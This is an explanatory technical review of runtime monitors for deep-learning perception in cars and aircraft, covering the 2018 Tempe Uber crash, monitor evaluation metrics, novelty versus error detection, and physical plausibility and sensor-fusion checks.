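# Knowledge-guided runtime monitoring of deep learning perception in safety-critical systems

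## What does a perception monitor do, and what kinds of knowledge can it use?

A perception system turns sensor signals into a description of the surroundings, such as "pedestrian ahead" or "runway below". Deep neural networks, which learn from labelled examples, now do much of this work in cars, aircraft and robots, and they can fail without any outward sign. A runtime monitor is a component that observes a perception system in operation and raises an alarm when the system's output is not trustworthy. The alarm triggers a fallback, which is a safer action such as braking, aborting a landing or handing control to a person. The monitored network is called the detector, and it usually draws labelled boxes around the objects in an image.

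A data-driven monitor uses a decision rule fitted entirely to data. A knowledge-guided monitor also uses information about the world beyond the detector's training data and signals, such as the laws of motion, camera geometry or the limits within which an aircraft may land.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in automated mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's logs to reconstruct the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's software never classified her as a pedestrian. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software classified her as a vehicle. The label changed to "other", the software's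 class for unknown objects, at 5.2 seconds and back to vehicle at 4.2. Between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds it switched several times between vehicle and other. It became bicycle at 2.6 seconds, other at 1.5 and bicycle again at 1.2.

The changing labels caused errors later, when the software predicted where objects would go. It based each prediction on the object's recorded positions, but discarded them whenever the label changed. The software therefore kept treating a woman walking steadily towards the car's lane as a new object, and predicted that she would stand still or travel along the neighbouring lane. It did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. By design, it then withheld braking for one second without alerting the operator, because Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her.

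The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the Tempe crash was the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors. The crash was therefore not only a perception failure. But it shows that perception can fail without triggering a fault report, since the system described the road incorrectly while the car reported no sensor or system fault during the trip.

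Yet a monitor could have spotted a contradiction in the log without knowing the true scene, because one physical object does not turn from a vehicle into a bicycle in 1.6 seconds. At 3.9 seconds before impact, after two changes of label, the car was still about 74 metres from the point of impact. Braking within Uber's own limits would have stopped it in a little over 40 metres, by simple arithmetic that ignores processing delay. Nobody can tell from a single crash whether a rule strict enough to fire after two label changes would also fire constantly on harmless flicker.

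Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes. The company told investigators that the new version would have identified Herzberg and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before impact (Fortune, 2019). Volvo, which built the car, simulated the factory-fitted emergency braking that Uber's design switched off in automated mode. The simulated car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations of her walking path. Both results come from the companies involved, and Volvo's simulation assumed ideal sensors.

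### From sensor to planner

Uber's system illustrates the usual chain of stages. The car carried a lidar, which measures distance with laser light, along with eight radars and eleven cameras. A detection stage combined their signals to find and classify objects. A tracker followed each object over time and calculated its heading and speed, a prediction stage generated its possible paths, and a planner adjusted the steering and speed to avoid conflicts. An error in one stage carries into the next. In Tempe, a wrong label led to a lost track, which led to a wrong prediction and then a plan to keep driving.

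*Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) breaks the camera part of this chain into smaller steps. Software may first clean up the digital image, for instance by removing noise. The network then proposes boxes, and a final step deletes those that overlap a better-scoring box. The detector may miss an object (a missed detection) or report one that is not there (a ghost). It may also give a real object the wrong class, or draw its box in the wrong place or at the wrong size.

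The consequences of these errors differ greatly. A car that mistakes a tree for a street lamp will probably drive no differently, but one that fails to detect a pedestrian may kill them. The monitor's speed also matters. Cheng and colleagues consider it realistic for a perception module to process ten images a second. At the speed of the Tempe car, about 20 metres a second, the car would travel ten metres while a monitor waited for five images before raising an alarm.

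### Why a monitor cannot simply check the answer

For some hazards, a safety engineer can write the check directly. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin et al., 2024) gives the example of an industrial robot that must not collide with people. A laser measures the distance to any obstacle, and the monitor compares it with the robot's braking distance. A camera provides no such measurement. Nobody knows how to write a rule over raw pixel values that separates a pedestrian from a parked van, which is why engineers use neural networks for this task.

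In the laboratory, developers find a detector's errors by comparing its boxes with the ground truth, the correct labels that usually come from human annotators. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) points out that there are no such labels after deployment. A component that could supply them would make the detector unnecessary. The detector's own confidence is not a safe substitute. Cheng and colleagues trained networks to read handwritten digits and then gave them 10,000 pictures of clothing. For around 4,000 of the pictures, the network assigned some digit a probability of at least 0.95.

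A monitor therefore has to rely on indirect evidence. It can look for disagreement between sensors, conflict with domain knowledge such as Newton's laws, inconsistency over time, or odd patterns of activity inside the network. These signs can appear when the detector is right and be absent when it is wrong, so every monitor produces both false alarms and missed alarms.

### How to count errors and alarms

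To score a detector, researchers first have to decide when a box is close enough to the truth. The standard measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

IoU(A, B) = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

Whether a detection counts as an error depends partly on the chosen threshold for intersection over union (IoU). Suppose the true box around a runway is 100 by 100 pixels, and the detector draws a box of the same size 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, so the IoU is about 0.67. This is a correct detection at the common threshold of 0.5. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, set the threshold at 0.7 for runway detection because landing requires accurate positions, so they would count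 the same box as an error.

At a given threshold, a detector's precision is the share of its boxes that match a real object, and its recall is the share of real objects that it finds. Monitors also have precision and recall, but for a monitor, a "positive" is an alarm, and a true positive is an alarm on a wrong output. So when a detector misses a pedestrian (a false negative for the detector) and the monitor raises an alarm, the alarm is a true positive.

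Suppose a detector is wrong on 50 of 1,000 images, and a monitor raises an alarm on 40 of those 50 and on 95 of the 950 that the detector got right. The monitor's true positive rate, or recall, is 40/50, or 80%. Its false positive rate is 95/950, or 10%. Its precision is 40/135, or about 30%, so about seven in ten alarms are false even though the false positive rate is only 10%. If both rates stay the same, precision falls as detector errors become rarer.

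Most monitors produce a score, and engineers choose the threshold at which it triggers an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more errors but causes more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under this curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct output. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Ferreira and colleagues prefer the area under the precision-recall curve when errors are much rarer than correct outputs, as they should be in a car. Safety engineers also measure safety gain (errors caught), residual hazard (errors missed) and availability cost (correct outputs rejected).

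### Operating limits, unusual inputs and actual errors

Researchers have set monitors to look for three different things, and the literature has often blurred them.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the written set of conditions under which a system is designed to work. For the runway detector, Dario and colleagues specified clear daylight, a fully visible runway with distinctive markings, and an aircraft inside an approach cone, between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles out, descending at 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, with no more than 10 degrees of roll, among other limits. An aircraft on a 5-degree descent is outside the ODD even if the image is sharp, and position sensors can show this before the detector processes the image. Checking these limits does not show whether the detector works inside them. The Tempe car was on a mapped route and a dry road, within its 45 mph limit, and Uber did not restrict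 driving at night.

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is unlike the detector's training data. A runway in fog is OOD for a detector trained only on clear-weather images, and people in winter coats are OOD for a pedestrian detector trained only on summer images. It is hard to decide how different an input must be to count as OOD. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened test photographs in steps, and the network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then to 55% and 38%. The definition does not determine at which step the photographs became OOD.

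They proposed a different target. Write f(x) for the detector's output on input x and Ω(x) for the correct answer. The model's scope is the set of inputs on which the two agree:

D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

Any input outside D_f is out-of-model-scope (OMS), meaning that this particular detector gets it wrong. A sharp daylight image from inside the approach cone is OMS if the detector puts its box on a taxiway, even though the training set contains thousands of similar images. Replacing the detector changes the scope but can leave the ODD and the training data unchanged. OOD and OMS overlap only partly, because networks get many unusual inputs right and some ordinary ones wrong.

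Even the training data can fail to match the ODD. Dario and colleagues checked a public set of 12,212 synthetic runway images against their approach cone and found that only 64% fell inside it.

Researchers have not yet settled on definitions of OOD and OMS. Guérin and colleagues treat them as two ways to evaluate the same monitors. Dario and colleagues use the terms to classify monitors, and they reserve "OOD monitor" for one that examines only the input. They argue that once a monitor reads the network's internal values, nobody can tell whether an anomaly comes from a strange image or from the network's misreading of an ordinary one. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) calls an input "out-of-model-scope" when the network's internal representation lacks the features on which its prediction depends. By that definition, an input could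 be out of scope even if the prediction happened to be right. Guérin's definition, in which OMS means error, is the one that matches what a safety engineer wants to catch.

### What counts as knowledge

von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues (2019), in *Informed Machine Learning*, surveyed ways to build knowledge into the training of networks, and asked of each method where the knowledge comes from, what form it takes and where it enters. The same questions suit monitors. Sorted by content, the knowledge that a perception monitor can use falls into roughly five kinds.

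| Content | What people know | What a monitor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Solid bodies do not jump | Whether a car has moved 30 metres in a tenth of a second |
| Geometric | Distant things look small | Whether a box is far too tall for a person at the measured distance |
| Part and whole | People have heads and legs | Whether a "pedestrian" has legs, or something that hides them |
| Temporal | Objects persist | Whether a cyclist vanishes for one image and then returns |
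| Operational | Systems have limits, and roads have rules | Whether an aircraft is inside its approach cone |

The boundaries are loose. A limit on how far a car can move between images is physical and temporal at once.

The form of the knowledge matters as much as its content, because it determines who can inspect it. Anyone who can read a written rule, such as a speed limit or a logical statement, can inspect it. A simulation or sensor model holds knowledge less directly. It predicts what a sensor should receive if the detector's description is correct, and the monitor compares the prediction with the actual signal. Engineers can examine its equations, though perhaps not every result. The third form is a network that someone else has already trained, in particular a foundation model, which is a large network pretrained on broad data and reused for many tasks.

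Whether such a network counts as domain knowledge is disputed. von Rueden and colleagues require prior knowledge to exist in advance and separately from the data, and the eight forms in their survey, which range from equations and logic rules to simulation results and human feedback, do not include a pretrained network. *Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge* (2021) is stricter, requiring a source independent of data and a formal representation. A foundation model has neither. It could arguably meet the survey's requirement, because a network pretrained on other images is at least separate from the data of the detector it monitors. It also brings in information that the detector lacks, which is a fair reason to class it with knowledge-guided monitors. But an engineer can find a mistake in a written rule by reading it, whereas a pretrained network can only be tested, and it may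 fail on the same inputs as the detector.

### Where knowledge enters

*Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) groups monitors by whether they observe the detector's input, internal representation or output, and concludes that no single monitor covers every risk. A monitor can also check the detector against other sensors.

Knowledge used at the input mostly consists of operating limits, and the approach cone is a typical example. The monitor can reject an image before the detector runs, but this check doesn't show how the detector would have handled the image.

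Each layer of the network represents an input as a list of numbers, called an embedding. A safety engineer cannot interpret these numbers directly, and no one can write a sensible rule about, for example, the 311th one. A monitor can apply knowledge to an embedding only after someone has linked its numbers to concepts, which are properties that people can name, such as "leg" or "occluded".

Rules are easiest to write for the output, because boxes and labels already refer to things in the world. Ferreira and colleagues describe one monitor that looks for objects flickering in and out of successive video images, and another whose designers translated clauses of the highway code into logical assertions. But output rules can only test what the detector reports, so if it misses a pedestrian in a single image, there is no box to test.

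Other sensors can help in that case. One monitor in the same survey compares the detector's boxes in images from two cameras and treats an object that appears in only one view as a suspected missed detection. Another compares lidar points with the detector's division of the image into regions such as road. Both depend on the task having some geometry to compare. Lidar distance readings can confirm that something solid stands at the roadside, but they cannot show whether the sign there gives a speed limit of 30 or 80.

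## What can a monitor learn from data alone, and which failures does it miss?

Some errors can't be checked against a physical rule or a second sensor, such as a 30 speed limit sign misread as 80. A monitor can still look for such errors without hand-written facts about roads or signs, by comparing the detector's scores and the embeddings behind them with those the same network produced on its training data. If developers have kept labelled examples of the detector's errors, the monitor can learn from those too.

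### Scores from the output

A classifier's last layer produces one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits x₁, …, xₙ into positive numbers that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

The simplest monitor raises an alarm when the largest softmax probability falls below a threshold. For example, if the logits for pedestrian, cyclist and sign are 4, 1 and 0, softmax gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.94, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.9 raises no alarm.

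The exponential exaggerates gaps between logits, which helps explain why a digit-reading network can assign 95% confidence to a picture of a shirt. Temperature scaling softens this effect by dividing every logit by a constant T greater than one before softmax. With T = 3, the 0.94 in the example drops to 0.61. Cheng and colleagues tried this value on their digit network and found that a threshold of 0.6 then filtered out a large part of the clothing pictures without hurting performance on digits. But they had the clothing pictures available when they chose T and the threshold, whereas an engineer has no examples of a novelty that nobody has foreseen.

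Softmax also throws information away. Logits of 14, 11 and 10 give "pedestrian" the same 0.94 as logits of 4, 1 and 0, because only the differences count. The energy score keeps the overall size:

E(x) = −log Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

The energy is −4.07 for the smaller logits and −14.07 for the larger ones. The monitor raises an alarm when the energy is high, on the assumption that familiar inputs produce larger logits than unfamiliar ones.

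### Distance from the training data

A monitor can also measure how far a new embedding lies from the embeddings of the training images at an earlier layer of the network. For a single internal value h, with mean μ and standard deviation σ over the training data, the z-score, z = (h − μ)/σ, gives this distance in standard deviations. If the values follow a normal distribution, about 99.7% lie within three standard deviations of the mean, so a monitor might raise an alarm when |z| exceeds 3.

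Checking values one at a time misses strange combinations. Take two neurons, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that usually rise and fall together (a correlation of 0.9). A new image produces 2 on one and −2 on the other. Neither value is remarkable, but the pair almost never occurs. The Mahalanobis distance accounts for this:

D(x) = √[(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)]

Here h and μ are lists of values, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the values vary together. The unusual pair (2, −2) has a distance of 8.9, while (2, 2), where both neurons have the same value, has a distance of 2.1.

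This distance still relies on the assumption that the training embeddings form one bell-shaped cloud, or one cloud per class. Real classes may be less uniform. Within "vehicle", for example, lorries seen from behind and cars seen from the side could form separate clusters, with the mean in the empty space between them. A nearest-neighbour monitor avoids the assumption by storing the training embeddings and measuring the distance from the new embedding to the k-th closest of them. This needs more memory and a search for every object.

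### Box abstraction

Box abstraction uses a yes-or-no test instead of a distance. Schotschneider and colleagues describe an early version by Henzinger and others. It records the range of each hidden neuron's values during training and raises an alarm when a new value falls outside that range.

In a layer with two neurons, four training images of pedestrians, all detected correctly, might have the embeddings (1, 2), (2, 1), (2, 3) and (8, 7). The first neuron ranges from 1 to 8 and the second from 1 to 7, so the box is [1, 8] × [1, 7]. A new image at (9, 4) falls outside the box and triggers an alarm. Another at (5, 5) falls inside and passes, even though most of the box is empty and the nearest training point is 3.6 units away. By comparison, three of the training points lie within 2 units of one another.

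One remedy is to group the points first and draw a box around each group. The three close points get the box [1, 2] × [1, 3], and (8, 7) gets its own box, with some margin added so that it can contain other points. The image at (5, 5) now triggers an alarm. Box Abstraction Monitors, a method for object detectors by Wu and others, combine boxes in this way to form irregular boundaries, with little extra computation.

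Suppose the detector had got the fourth image wrong. The image's embedding is then poor evidence of where the detector can be trusted, yet including it stretches the box from an area of 2 to an area of 42. Guérin and colleagues tested leaving misclassified training images out when building the boxes. One of their networks misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images. Leaving these images out takes almost no extra work, and across 54 test scenarios it modestly raised the monitor's average recall of errors, from 0.75 to 0.77. Average precision stayed at 0.68, though a paired statistical test found a slight loss.

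Every example used to build a box passes by construction, whereas engineers usually set the threshold of a distance score so that a few per cent of the training data fail. A method from Cheng and colleagues also passes all its training examples. It reduces each neuron to on or off, so that a layer becomes a string of ones and zeros, and raises an alarm if a new string differs from every string stored in training in more than a chosen number of places, which can be zero. Both methods guarantee only that the training examples pass, and the detector may still be wrong about a new image that passes.

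### Networks trained to predict errors

All of these scores measure hesitation or unfamiliarity and rely on it going together with error. A monitor can aim at the error directly. Developers already have a loss function ℓ, which gives a number for how wrong an output f(x) is when the correct answer is y. They can train a second model g to predict that number from the input or its embedding, by minimising

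Σᵢ (g(xᵢ) − ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ))²

over labelled examples. In operation g needs no labels, and the monitor raises an alarm when the predicted loss is too high.

In *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) point out that the entropy of a classifier's predicted probabilities, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, is an estimate of its own loss, and ask when that estimate can be trusted. Suppose a classifier gives "pedestrian" 0.9 and "cyclist" 0.1, for an entropy of 0.33. If only 60% of such cases are pedestrians, the average logarithmic loss is 0.98, three times the classifier's estimate. A separate loss predictor is useful if it can learn where such gaps occur.

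In *Runtime Verification for Visual Deep Learning Systems With Loss Prediction*, Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues apply loss prediction to vision. They start from the observation that networks with remarkable benchmark results readily fail after minor changes in the data. A predicted loss is more useful to a safety engineer than a label of "familiar" or "strange", because the loss can be small for a box drawn slightly too wide and large for a missed pedestrian. That benefit depends on the loss function, and standard training losses do not weight mistakes by how dangerous they are.

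The method also needs examples of the network's mistakes to learn from. A network that gets 127 of 50,000 training images wrong provides very few, so developers have to hold back labelled data or search for failures. The predictor then learns the kinds of failure they found. It is also a network trained on similar images, so fog that neither network has seen could mislead both.

A large advantage of monitors that learn from whole images or scenes is that they can catch objects the detector missed, which have no box to score. Schotschneider and colleagues describe a monitor by Yatbaz and others that looks for missed objects in lidar data by reading activity patterns throughout the detector's main network. Patterns in early layers gave better warning than those in the last layer. Monitors without written rules can therefore address missed detections if they are designed to.

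### Familiar failures and novel successes

In 2022, researchers evaluated most published data-driven monitors on how well they detected unfamiliar inputs. Guérin and colleagues argued that this was the wrong test, because a network can handle an unfamiliar input correctly and can also make errors on familiar ones.

A novelty monitor has no basis for raising an alarm when the detector mistakenly draws a box around a taxiway in clear daylight. It may also reject a correctly detected pedestrian because the image is unusually bright. Even a perfect novelty monitor would behave this way.

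Guérin and colleagues measured how much this matters. They used three collections of small images as familiar data: CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, which show 10 and 100 kinds of object, and SVHN, which shows house numbers. They paired each with nine unfamiliar sets. Three contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained adversarial attacks, small changes designed to make a network fail. They tested each pairing with two network designs, which gave the 54 scenarios.

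The first experiment simulated a perfect novelty detector by using the known labels of which images were familiar. On the sets with new classes, its median recall of the network's errors was below 0.93, so in most of those scenarios it missed more than 7% of the errors despite classifying every image correctly as familiar or new. Recall was lower still for altered and attacked images. Precision was perfect for new classes, where every answer available to the network is wrong, but lower for the other sets because the network often still answered correctly.

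The 7% depends heavily on the mix of images. A test might contain 1,000 familiar images, of which the network gets 50 wrong, and 1,000 images of new classes, all of which it gets wrong. A perfect novelty detector would catch 1,000 of the 1,050 errors, or 95%. If a vehicle instead meets ten novel images for every 1,000 familiar ones, the same detector would catch 10 of 60 errors, or 17%. Benchmarks with a large share of novel images therefore overstate the share of errors a novelty monitor would catch in a vehicle that rarely meets them.

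The second experiment compared six real monitors: Mahalanobis distance, box abstraction, maximum softmax probability, energy, and the last two again with ReAct, a technique that clips the highest values in the network's last layer. Box abstraction had clearly the highest recall when the target was the network's errors, but not when the target was novelty. The benefit of ReAct was also clearest when the target was errors. A developer choosing from a table of novelty scores could therefore pick the wrong monitor. The experiment used classifiers of small images, and the researchers chose the best threshold in hindsight for every monitor that needed one. The results are better evidence that rankings depend on the target than that any one monitor is suitable for use in a car.

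Later work supports the distinction, but error has not become the standard target. Of the 16 monitors that Schotschneider and colleagues tabulated in 2025, only three catch wrong answers on ordinary inputs or missed objects. Most look for novelty or shifted data. Outside vision, *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of foundation models for tables of data, found the second gap again in experiments on income and hospital readmission records, where the data changed in ways that did not harm the model's predictions. A measure of how far data have shifted gives only the size of the shift, so it cannot show whether the shift made predictions worse.

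### False objects and faulty benchmarks

Object detectors complicate monitoring because one image can contain both familiar and unfamiliar things. *Mitigating Hallucinations in YOLO-based Object Detection Models* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studies hallucinations in YOLO, a widely used family of fast detectors. A hallucination occurs when the detector draws a confident box with a known label around something that belongs to none of its classes. A false pedestrian, for example, can make a car brake hard for no reason. A filter checks each box and relabels it as unknown if its score is too unusual.

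Published results for these filters on YOLO had been poor, partly because the test data was flawed. A standard set of 1,852 images was supposed to contain no objects from the detector's classes. He and colleagues ran a network that recognises more than 500 categories over the set and found 220 such objects in 104 images, about 13% of everything the detectors had found there. Whenever a detector correctly boxed a car in one of these images and the filter accepted it, the benchmark counted the detection as a hallucination.

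The usual measure in this field is FPR95, the share of boxes on unfamiliar images that get through the filter when engineers set its threshold to keep 95% of the boxes on familiar images. The mislabelled images had made the filters' published scores worse than they should have been. Removing those images lowered FPR95 by 9.85 percentage points for a detector of everyday objects trained on the PASCAL-VOC dataset, and by 5.58 points for a driving detector trained on BDD-100K.

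The familiar images had the opposite fault. About 16.5% of those in the driving set contained at least one object from outside the detector's classes. If the detector draws a box around such an object and the filter rightly rejects it, the standard procedure counts the rejection as a mistake. The engineer then loosens the threshold to get back to 95%, which lets more hallucinations through. He et al. estimated these counts with another network, so the figures include that network's errors.

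Unusual members of familiar classes also loosen the threshold. Some birds in PASCAL-VOC have such rare shapes or colours that the filter scores them as more anomalous than most unknown objects. Without these outliers, FPR95 for the nearest-neighbour filter fell from 54% to 45%. For the energy filter it stayed at 93%, so that filter stopped almost no unknown objects. He et al. recommend reporting results both with and without outliers. For a car, the result with outliers matters more, because the car must also recognise pedestrians who look unusual, such as someone in a carnival costume.

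They then collected images of things that resemble the detector's classes without belonging to them, and trained the detector itself further to treat those things as background. On the driving benchmark, this training and a filter together cut hallucinations by 88%. Wu, He and colleagues have since extended the work to other detector designs, in a paper in press at *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence*. The extended version separates the two effects on new test sets of 1,000 images each, one with objects similar to the known classes ("near") and one with clearly different objects or none ("far").

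| False boxes | Original detector | With nearest-neighbour filter | After further training | Further training and filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, near | 701 | 363 | 133 | 80 |
| Driving, far | 666 | 371 | 85 | 47 |
| Everyday objects, near | 946 | 443 | 326 | 134 |
| Everyday objects, far | 440 | 174 | 131 | 60 |

Further training alone removed more false boxes than the filter alone in every row. On the near driving set, it removed 81%, against 48% for the filter. Further training also lowered accuracy on familiar images by about one percentage point. A team that can retrain its detector should probably do so before relying on a monitor to remove false boxes, though many teams buy their detectors and cannot retrain them.

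The counts measure only false detections, because every box the detector draws on these test sets is wrong by definition. They don't measure how many pedestrians it misses or how often it errs on ordinary streets. Fewer boxes are also not always safer. A deer labelled "pedestrian" counts as a hallucination on this benchmark, but the label might make a car brake, whereas a detector trained to treat the deer as background gives the planner no obstacle to avoid.

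### The case for alarms on novelty

The strongest reason to keep novelty monitors is that developers can build them from the training data alone. Other methods need labelled errors, which are often missing where they would be most useful. Before a car enters a new city or a hospital installs a new camera, nobody has recorded the detector's mistakes under the new conditions, so developers cannot train a loss predictor on those mistakes or score a monitor against them.

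*OOD Detectors Are Best Used Runtime Verifiers, Not Semantic Shift Classifiers*, a position paper, argues that researchers undersell novelty monitors by testing whether they notice letters shown to a network trained on digits. It holds that the monitors are better used to catch subtle changes that leave an image's meaning intact but lower the network's accuracy. According to the paper, these monitors measure how much support an input has in the training data, and a network needs that support to be reliably right. The paper supports this position with a cost-benefit analysis of polyp segmentation, the task of outlining growths in medical images. In *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues cite a study in which a change of medical centre or lighting significantly reduced polyp detection, even though the developers had trained for such variation.

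If reliable answers require support in the training data, a lack of support justifies caution even when the detector happens to be right. A correct box in fog that the detector was never tested in may be luck, and the developer has no measurements to show otherwise. On this view, some of the false alarms that Guérin and colleagues count against novelty monitors are acceptable because they keep the system from relying on untested behaviour. But support does not guarantee a right answer, so the absence of an alarm on a familiar image is weak evidence that the detector is correct.

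Developers can overlook errors that a monitor misses if they test it only on altered images. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues suggest that checking a correctness monitor may only require showing that it flags artificially altered images, which is far easier than measuring the network's accuracy on every plausible input. But the perfect novelty detector that Guérin and colleagues simulated would pass that check and still miss every error on unaltered images.

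One compromise is to combine the two targets. *When to Trust a PFN* proposes a signal that estimates the loss of accuracy directly and uses the measure of changed data as a gate to confirm a shift. This design could avoid many alarms on inputs that are new but harmless. It would still miss a taxiway mistaken for a runway in clear daylight, because the gate blocks the alarm when the data have not shifted.

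## How can physical and operational rules expose a wrong detection?

A detector's box around a taxiway may conflict with geometry or physics even if a novelty monitor does not flag it. Real objects come in a limited range of sizes, move at limited speeds and reflect light and radio waves in predictable ways. A plausibility check tests whether the reported object could exist at the reported place.

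Take a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. An object's real height follows from its height in the image and its distance:

height = pixels × distance / focal length

Suppose the detector reports a pedestrian 100 pixels tall at a distance of 50 metres. The formula gives a height of 100 × 50 / 1,000 = 5 metres. No person is that tall, so the class or the distance is wrong, but the check cannot show which. If the object is a person 1.8 metres tall, the same formula gives a distance of only 18 metres, and the car has far less room to brake than the 50 metres its planner is using.

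### From a rule to a tolerance

Neither the box height nor the distance is exact. If the box height is accurate to 5 pixels and the distance to 10%, the real height lies between 95 × 45 / 1,000 = 4.3 metres and 105 × 55 / 1,000 = 5.8 metres, which is still too tall for a pedestrian. At a claimed distance of 25 metres, however, the calculated height is 2.5 metres and the range is 2.1 to 2.9 metres, so a monitor that accepts people up to 2.2 metres tall has to accept this box. The uncertainty also grows with distance. A person 1.8 metres tall fills only 18 pixels at 100 metres, so an error of 5 pixels changes the calculated height by 28%.

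A lower limit on height is harder to set, because a parked car may hide a person's legs. *UniMetric* (2026), a method for recovering real-world scale from images, prompts a vision-language model (a network that answers questions about pictures) to estimate a range of plausible heights for each object and identify which objects are partly hidden. A monitor could use this information to apply the lower limit only to objects in full view.

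When several measurements bear on one detection, engineers can combine their errors in a single statistic. They divide each error eᵢ by its standard deviation σᵢ, square it and add the results:

s = Σᵢ (eᵢ / σᵢ)²

If the errors are independent and normally distributed, s follows a chi-square distribution. With two measurements, s exceeds 9.2 in about one of every hundred correct cases. Errors of two and three standard deviations give s = 4 + 9 = 13, which would trigger an alarm at a threshold of 9.2.

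*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) applies this kind of test to the runway points that a network locates for an approaching aircraft, adapting a method that satellite-navigation receivers use to find faulty signals. On ordinary validation images, the test statistic closely followed the chi-square distribution. The researchers then shifted predicted points to 184 metres in front of their true positions, and the statistic separated these cases from the correct ones. Because this error is very large, the experiment does not show how well the test would catch smaller ones.

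### Combining doubts from several sensors

A single failed check may not justify braking, since the map could be out of date or a sensor reading could be inaccurate. In *A Plausibility-based Fault Detection Method for High-level Fusion Perception Systems*, Geissler, Unnervik and Paulitsch (2020) instead use each check to adjust a degree of belief. Their method is designed for a network of roadside sensors. A central computer merges the sensors' lists of tracked objects for use by automated vehicles.

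For each object and each sensor, the method divides one unit of belief between three possibilities:

m(exists) = t × q

m(does not exist) = t × (1 − q)

m(unknown) = 1 − t

The number t describes how reliably the sensor could detect the object. It falls if the sensor is generally unreliable, if the object lies outside its field of view or if another object blocks the view. The number q describes how plausible the object is, given its tracking history, its distance from the road on a digital map and physical limits such as a top speed of 80 metres per second.

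With t = 0.9 and q = 0.99, the belief in existence is 0.89, the belief in non-existence is 0.01 and 0.10 remains unknown. If the same object appears 3.5 metres off the road, the map check multiplies q by 0.37, which lowers the belief in existence to 0.33 and raises the belief in non-existence to 0.57.

The method then uses a rule from Dempster-Shafer theory, a branch of probability that treats ignorance separately from disbelief, to merge the sensors' beliefs. The final existence probability is the merged belief in existence plus half of the unknown share. For the object on the road, one sensor alone gives a probability of 0.94. A second sensor with the same reading raises this to 0.99. But if the second sensor has a clear view of the spot and detects nothing, the probability falls to about 0.48.

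Two more checks apply to the merged object. A tracker can keep an object on its list for a while by prediction alone, after every sensor has lost it. The observation-history check blocks any rise in the belief that an object exists unless at least one sensor has made a new measurement. The size and speed check flags objects under 2 metres in both length and width that move faster than 20 metres per second (72 km/h). Pedestrians and cyclists do not reach that speed and cars are larger, so the method moves all belief in such an object's existence to "unknown". A car half hidden behind a lorry can look small enough to fail this check, though Geissler and colleagues expect such mistakes to be brief.

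The method was tested in simulations of a motorway with twelve radars and a crossroads with two lidars. The simulated faults were a radar turned by a few degrees, a radar that confirmed new objects too quickly, and a lidar with part of its view blocked, as if by mud. Each fault lowered the existence probability of objects near the faulty sensor. The tests also measured misses, which occur when a sensor with a clear view does not report an object that other sensors do. The turned radar and the blocked lidar had more misses than before. When a radar confirmed objects too quickly, however, misses rose at its neighbours because they could not confirm its false objects, so the miss count alone would have pointed to the wrong sensors.

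The analysis averages over five-second intervals and assumes one fault at a time. It can show that a sensor needs repair, but the study gives no detection rate for a single wrong object at a single moment.

### Checking positions and speeds in a moving car

A car has to check each object within a fraction of a second, preferably on a processor that meets the standards for safety functions. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues, 2021) combines a sensor check and a motion check in a lightweight monitor built for this purpose.

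The sensor check divides the 100 by 100 metres around the car into cells 0.5 metres wide and uses lidar points to estimate the probability that each cell contains an obstacle. If the detector reports an object where the cells are empty, the object is probably false. An occupied cell that no reported object covers points to a missed detection. The smallest position error that this check is certain to catch is

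d = √2 × (c + s) + 3u

where c is the cell width, s is a safety margin of 0.1 metres and u is the uncertainty in the object's edges. If the edges are exact, d is 0.85 metres. An uncertainty of 0.1 metres raises it to 1.15. Buerkle and colleagues consider an error of about 1 metre dangerous, because it can put a pedestrian on the wrong side of the kerb.

The motion check predicts an object's next position from its last position, speed and heading, and raises an alarm if the measured position differs by more than the combined uncertainty. It also rejects impossible turns and accelerations above 7 m/s². For example, if a pedestrian's reported speed jumps from 1 to 4 m/s in 0.1 seconds, the implied acceleration is 30 m/s², well above the limit. If each speed measurement is uncertain by 1 m/s, the limit catches jumps of more than 7 × 0.1 + √2 × 1 = 2.1 m/s over the same interval.

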